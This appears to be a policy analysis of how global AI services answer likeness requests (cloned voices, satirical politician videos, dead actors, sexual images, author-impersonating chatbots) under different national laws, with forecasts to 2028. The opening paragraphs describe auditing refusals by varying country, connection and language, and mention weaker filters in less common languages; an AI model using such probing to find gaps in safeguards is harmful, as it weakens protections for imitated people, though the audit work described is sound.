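Researchers could test whether AI services apply different rules in different countries by sending the same cloning requests from several of them. Voices would be legally simplest, because an actor could privately agree to let colleagues abroad try to clone hers without showing proof of consent. If the services refused only in countries with strict rules, they would be applying those rules through a filter or a location check.

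Small changes to the experiment would show which layer of the service causes a refusal. A tester in Germany could repeat the request through an American connection to separate the effect of the connection from that of the account's registered country. Another could send the request in English and then in Hindi to distinguish a weak filter from a lenient policy. If the company sells direct access to the underlying model, a third could send the request there. A refusal that occurs only in the app probably comes from the app's instructions or filters. Researchers would need to repeat these tests over several months because companies change their settings without notice.

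Testing with sexual images is harder, because the tester might commit the offence. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or create a legal safe harbour for tests that use images people have donated for the purpose. The Commission could still add a safe harbour to its draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

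The pending Grok cases also offer a natural experiment. If the Commission or Ofcom orders X to change what Grok will generate, testers in Texas and Jakarta can check whether Grok's output changes there in the same week.

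## How a global AI service would answer the same requests under each outcome

Suppose a company sells the same general AI service in almost every country, and the service makes text, speech, pictures and video. Five users each ask it to imitate a real person without showing that the person agreed. An advertiser wants a soft-drink commercial in a living singer's voice. A comedian wants a realistic video of a serving minister announcing a tax on bicycles. A producer wants an actor who died in California in 2010 to star in a new film. An office worker wants a nude picture of a colleague. A reader wants a chatbot that talks as if it were a living novelist.

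### How the law treats each request

The table covers five legal systems. Denmark had not passed its bill as of the last reports in October, so the table uses Cyprus, which copied the Danish text, instead. "Unsettled" marks a question that no statute or court has clearly answered.

| Request | United States | Cyprus | Germany | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in a living singer's voice | Unlawful in states that protect voices; no federal rule | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if listeners would think she endorsed the drink; unsettled if labelled | Unlawful |
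| Satirical video of a minister | Lawful | Lawful unless it is dangerous disinformation; unsettled where that begins | Courts weigh each case; unsettled for realistic clips | Lawful unless defamatory | No express exception for satire |
| Dead actor in a new film | Needs the heirs' consent in California, but not in many other states | Needs consent for 50 years; unsettled who can sell it | Probably lawful after 10 years, unless the role degrades him | Lawful | Close relatives can object |
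| Sexual image of a colleague | Publishing it is a federal crime, making it is not | Publishing it is a crime, and the EU bans tools without safeguards | Sharing it can breach older offences, and the EU ban applies | Making it, or asking someone to make it, is a crime | Breaches the portrait right, and perhaps older offences |
| Chatbot talking as a living novelist | Unsettled | Outside the replica law, but users must know it is a machine | Unlawful if it passes off invented statements as hers; unsettled if labelled | Unsettled | Probably unlawful if it uses her name and picture |

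Legislators have thought least about chatbots. Neither the U.S. Senate bill nor the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which Cyprus uses, covers text. The bill protects a voice or visual likeness in a recording, image, film or transmission, and the definition covers only images, sound and video.

Older law may still apply to AI imitation. In 1973 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, former wife of the Shah of Iran, against a publisher that had printed an invented interview with her. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark won a case in London over a newspaper's spoof of his diaries. The column named its real author, but the judge found that a substantial number of readers took it for Clark's own work. One of Clark's grounds was the right in British copyright law not to be falsely named as the author of a work. China has come closest to addressing AI imitation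 directly. In 2022 its Supreme People's Court published, as a model for other judges, a ruling against an app whose users had built an AI companion from a public figure's name and pictures.

None of these cases protects a prose style, so a chatbot that offers to write like the novelist is much safer for the company than one that signs her name to its text.

The minister's video is difficult for a different reason, because the answer depends on how the clip looks to a stranger. Karsten Hønge, a Danish politician, has appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, according to B.T., and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, objects to being manipulated even in clips that carry the word "satire" at the end. In February 2024 a Berlin court barred an activist group from spreading a deepfake, which the group considered political art, in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the government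 would seek to ban the far-right AfD party. A tax on bicycles is a plausible policy in some cities, so a German lawyer would probably advise the comedian to choose a more obviously absurd tax.

Few of these rules bind the company that runs the service. Most make the advertiser, the comedian or the producer liable for publishing, and the NO FAKES Act would expressly shield general tools from liability for what their users publish. The clearest exceptions are the EU's ban on image tools without safeguards, the marking duties in the EU and several Asian countries, and China's requirement that providers prompt users to get consent. Judges in Mumbai and Beijing have ruled against companies over cloned voices, but those companies were offering particular people's voices. So when a general service refuses a request involving the singer, the minister, the actor or the novelist, it is usually making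 a commercial decision to avoid complaints and lawsuits.

### Three sets of answers

If the company applies the strictest rule everywhere, it treats every user as if they lived under the toughest law in any market it cares about. If it switches country by country, it checks where the user is and follows the law there. With a shared minimum, it refuses worldwide what nearly every country forbids and decides the rest for itself, so its answers may differ from a competitor's. The table leaves out China because the large American companies do not offer their chatbots in the mainland.

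| Request | Strictest rule everywhere | Country-by-country switching | Shared minimum, company decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's voice | Asks for proof of consent | Asks for proof in the EU and the US, accepts a ticked box in the UK | Asks for proof or accepts a ticked box, depending on the company |
| Minister | Refuses a realistic video, offers a cartoon | Allows it in the US and UK, adds a visible label in the EU | Some companies allow it with a label, others refuse |
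| Dead actor | Asks for the heirs' consent until 2080 | Asks for consent in California and Cyprus, allows it in Germany and the UK | Allows it until the heirs complain |
| Sexual image | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Novelist | Writes in her manner, refuses to speak as her | Speaks as her in the US with a notice that it is a machine, refuses in Germany | Speaks as her with a notice, until she complains |

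The singer can prove her consent by reading a sentence aloud into the service, as some voice-cloning companies already require. Nobody can do that for the dead actor, and a company has no easy way to find out who his heirs are or whether they have agreed. The NO FAKES Act would partly solve this by creating a public directory at the Copyright Office of people whose heirs have registered or renewed the right. A service anywhere in the world could check it before answering the producer. The heirs of someone who died ten or more years before the act became law would have to register within 90 days of its taking effect, and show that somebody had made authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the two years before enactment. An actor whose films are still on sale meets that test. If his heirs missed the deadline, they would probably lose the federal right but keep the one under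 California law.

Switching by country works badly for the film. The service can detect where the producer is, but the law that matters is the law where people watch the film. A producer in London could generate every scene lawfully and then be unable to release the film in California without the heirs' consent. Any producer with a distributor would have to ask the heirs, so allowing such requests in Britain would mostly help amateurs.

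AI companies' current policies are closest to a shared minimum. Nearly all prohibit sexual images of real people and deceptive impersonation, but they differ on imitating politicians and the dead, and on how much proof of consent a user must give.

### Who gains and who loses

Performers do best if the strictest rule applies everywhere, because a British singer would get the control that a German singer has. Estates would gain even more, because a company that required heirs' consent to imitate any dead person would give the trustees of Princess Diana's memorial fund the control that an American court refused them. Historians and documentary makers would be worse off, since they would need families' permission for films that are lawful at home without it.

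Satirists lose most from the strictest rule, and they have little chance to contest it, because no judge reviews a filter's refusals. Under the NO FAKES Act, a comedian in Lagos who wanted a removed clip restored would have to sign a statement in person before a notary and accept the jurisdiction of an American court. But anyone who knowingly misrepresented a clip in a complaint would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the clip is satire would count as a knowing misrepresentation.

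The bill gives platforms less help with satire. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip is not a digital replica owes only the actual damage. That protection concerns whether the clip is a realistic imitation, so it seems not to cover a platform that recognises the imitation but mistakes it for satire. Such a platform could owe $25,000 or more, which gives it a reason to take the comedian's video down.

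Switching by country suits the American comedian, who keeps the freedom American law gives. It is worse for performers, even those with strong rights at home. A singer in Copenhagen could have a clone removed in Denmark and still hear it on holiday in Spain. People in countries without a rule would get the version with the fewest checks, because a company that can already switch by country has no reason to spend money on verification where nobody requires it.

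With a shared minimum, a schoolteacher in Kampala has the same formal protection against sexual images as one in Berlin, though filters are often weaker in less common languages. If her pupils clone her voice for a joke, the result depends on which service they used and whether she finds the complaint form. A film star in the same position has an agent who can phone the company. The shared minimum therefore works best for famous people and companies, reasonably well for satirists who can try several services, and worst for ordinary people whose problem is something other than a sexual image.

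### What others have predicted

Few people have published predictions about replica law, and their predictions tend to be dates or general impressions instead of probabilities. The dates have been too optimistic. The Danish ministry first aimed to pass its law by late 2025 or early 2026, according to The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025). The law is now about a year late.

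In the United States, the law firm Manatt wrote after the NO FAKES Act's reintroduction in May 2026 that new revisions and co-sponsors might give the bill its "strongest chance yet of enactment". A unanimous committee vote in June seemed to confirm this, but Ted Cruz's objection stopped the bill in September. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt also raised free-speech concerns in the committee, and that Alex Padilla commented on the burden for platforms. All four sit on the committee, so its unanimous vote was a poor guide to what would happen on the floor.

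Predictions about Europe have been more accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread abroad, and this has partly happened. Eggers predicted in 2026 that France and Germany would not legislate on likeness soon, and so far they have not.

### A forecast to the end of 2028

The percentages below are judgements of how likely most of five companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and ElevenLabs) are to behave in each way on 31 December 2028. A difference of five or ten points between two of them means little. Somebody could check the companies' behaviour by sending the same requests on that date from, say, Germany, Texas, Britain and Nigeria.

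| Subject | Strictest rule everywhere | Country-by-country switching | Shared minimum, company decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Labelling | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Commercial voice and face cloning | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Satire | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Rights after death | 10 | 20 | 70 |

**Sexual deepfakes.** Under all three outcomes, the service would refuse to make a nude picture of a colleague. The outcomes differ on borderline requests, such as realistic pictures of real people in underwear, which X blocked only where they are illegal. The 70 per cent estimate is based on the companies already banning sexual images of real people in their worldwide policies, the little money these images earn a general service, and the risk of prosecution in many countries at once for a company that allows them. Even X, the most permissive company, applied its main restriction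 on Grok worldwide.

The first event to watch is Ofcom's next update on its investigation into X, which it planned for before the end of 2026. If Ofcom accepts safeguards that work only for British users, the chance of switching rises, perhaps to 20 per cent. The European Commission's guidelines on its ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could have the same effect if they explain how a company may limit its safeguards to the EU. The forecast covers only large companies. Undressing sites and downloaded models could keep producing such images however well the five companies behave.

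**Labelling.** The most likely result is a hidden mark on every picture worldwide, since that is the safe course, and visible labels that each company uses as it prefers. Visible labels are easier to vary by country. China and India require them, while the United States has no general federal duty. Switching visible labels by country gets 30 per cent because adding a caption for Indian users costs almost nothing.

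South Korea gave companies a grace period of at least a year before fines under its AI Basic Act, so the first fines could come as early as January 2027. If a large foreign company is fined for missing labels, the chance that the strictest rule prevails would rise by perhaps ten percentage points, since several Asian markets and the EU would then be enforcing similar duties. The US report on foreign trade barriers, due in spring 2027, could lower that chance. If it lists labelling duties as a barrier, American companies would have their government's support for showing visible labels only in countries that require them.

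**Commercial voice and face cloning.** A worldwide minimum already exists, since the main companies' terms forbid deceptive or unauthorised imitation. It is still unsettled what proof of consent a service must require. Checking consent costs money and drives away honest customers, and the NO FAKES Act would not require general tools to do it. Most websites did not show cookie banners everywhere, which also makes it less likely that services would apply the strictest rule worldwide. But a service is less likely to vary its rules by country than websites were, since most countries with a developed advertising market would punish the fake soft-drink commercial in some way.

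The NO FAKES Act will very probably lapse in January, and a successor has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. The successor would have the same wide support, but one senator could again block the quick route, and Thom Tillis, one of the current bill's main sponsors, is leaving the Senate. Raw Story describes Cruz's objection as part of a long-running rift with Marsha Blackburn over how to regulate AI, so a different lead sponsor might have an easier time. The act takes effect 180 days after the president signs it, so it would have to be signed by 4 July 2028 to be in force by the end of that year. If either chamber passes a successor during 2027, the strictest-rule outcome would have about a 25 per cent chance, mainly because platforms would build one complaints system for everybody.

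Denmark has about an 80 per cent chance of passing its bill by the end of 2027, since most parties backed the original agreement. Passing it would change the table very little, because the law would bind platforms only for Danish users. If anything, that limit favours switching.

**Satire.** Companies' policies differ more on imitating politicians than on any other request here. ElevenLabs blocks the voices of leading politicians, while OpenAI decided in 2025 to let users depict those who had not opted out. Court rulings will not make these policies converge, because American and German judges treat free speech so differently. A company also has little reason to write a separate satire policy for each country when it can refuse the risky requests, which is why switching by country gets a probability of only 15 per cent.

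Elections are the main thing that could change this, as the fake Biden phone call did at ElevenLabs. The French presidential election in April 2027 and the American one in November 2028 both fall within the forecast period. If a convincing fake appears to have swayed voters in France, most of the companies might refuse to make realistic imitations of politicians everywhere, and the probability of the strictest rule would rise to about 30 per cent. That probability would fall if an American court struck down another state law on election deepfakes.

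**Rights after death.** Only a minority of countries give heirs a right that a company could easily apply. In practice, families who complain loudly get results, as Martin Luther King's estate did with OpenAI, and others get nothing. Companies can continue this way for years at little expense. The strictest rule would require a family's consent before depicting anyone who died in the last 70 years, so a service following it would have to refuse most requests to depict twentieth-century historical figures.

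The American directory offers the best chance of a more orderly system. If Congress passed a successor to the NO FAKES Act with the same clauses before early April 2028, the 90-day registration period would end before the forecast does, and companies could check names against a public list. The probability of the strictest-rule outcome would then rise to about 20 per cent. If the act passes later or never, a dead actor's protection at the end of 2028 will depend mostly on whether his children have good legal representation.
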